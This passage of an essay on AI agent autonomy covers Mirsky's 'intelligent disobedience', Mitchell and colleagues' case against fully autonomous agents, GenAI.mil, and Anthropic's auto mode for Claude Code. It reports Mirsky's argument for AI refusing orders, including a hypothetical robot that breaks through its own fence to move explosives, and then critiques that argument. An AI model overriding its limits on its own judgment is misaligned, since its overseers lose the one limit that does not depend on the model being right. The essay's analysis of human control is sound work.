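That line of research survives mainly in academic work. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) cites the Elves as an early example of an agent that acted without explicit approval, so the link is documented, though only by citation. Mirsky places the Elves at the "support" level of a scale of autonomy, which seems too low. They cancelled meetings by themselves, and they decided when to hand control back to a person, an ability Mirsky uses to define a level two steps higher.

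### Assistants in the US military

In December 2025 the US Defense Department opened GenAI.mil, a website that gave its staff access to a government version of Google's Gemini. This commercial product was much closer to PAL's original aim of relieving headquarters staff of paperwork than anything the Army had used in 2010. The department's best-known rule on human control, Directive 3000.09, was last reissued in 2023 and requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive covers weapons, so it doesn't specify what an officer must check in a briefing that Gemini drafted, even if a commander later relies on that briefing to choose a target.

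### How much autonomy to allow

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) that risk grows as users give up more control. Language models make mistakes that look correct. A person can catch these when a system only answers questions, but when it takes many steps, each mistake feeds into the next step. The more an agent can do, the more damage an attacker can do by hijacking it, and people who trust the agent too much will take longer to notice problems. They therefore favor "semi-autonomous" systems that keep some human control.

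Whether Claude Code and Codex are fully autonomous depends on what counts as full autonomy. Mitchell and colleagues define it as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints", which excludes both tools as long as the sandbox and the permission rules hold. But their scale of agents leaves out the constraints and puts any model that creates and executes new code at the top, with the system in control, so both tools already qualify. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats autonomy as a design choice separate from ability, so a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action.

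The argument against constant consultation is that it defeats the purpose of delegating. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says users can't start a large task and walk away, because the agent keeps stopping to ask. Pattie Maes made much the same argument about overloaded people in the 1990s. Anthropic reports that business customers using auto mode complete about 25 percent more code changes, although teams that adopt such tools early may have been more productive anyway.

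Mirsky goes further and argues that obedience can be dangerous. A guide dog refuses to step into traffic even when its handler tells it to, and a good artificial teammate should sometimes refuse too. The argument is persuasive for refusals, which usually leave things as they are. But Mirsky extends it to a warehouse robot that breaks through its own fence to move explosives away from a fire. If the robot were wrong about the fire, it would be outside its fence with explosives, and its builders would have lost the one limit that didn't depend on its judgment.

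Anthropic's experiment weakens the case for controlling agents by having busy people approve each action. It doesn't refute Mitchell and colleagues, because people can also keep control by approving plans, setting firm limits and undoing mistakes. But those methods require someone to decide beforehand what the agent must never do. For most users of coding agents, the developer now decides this by writing the classifier's rules, which it can change in the next update.
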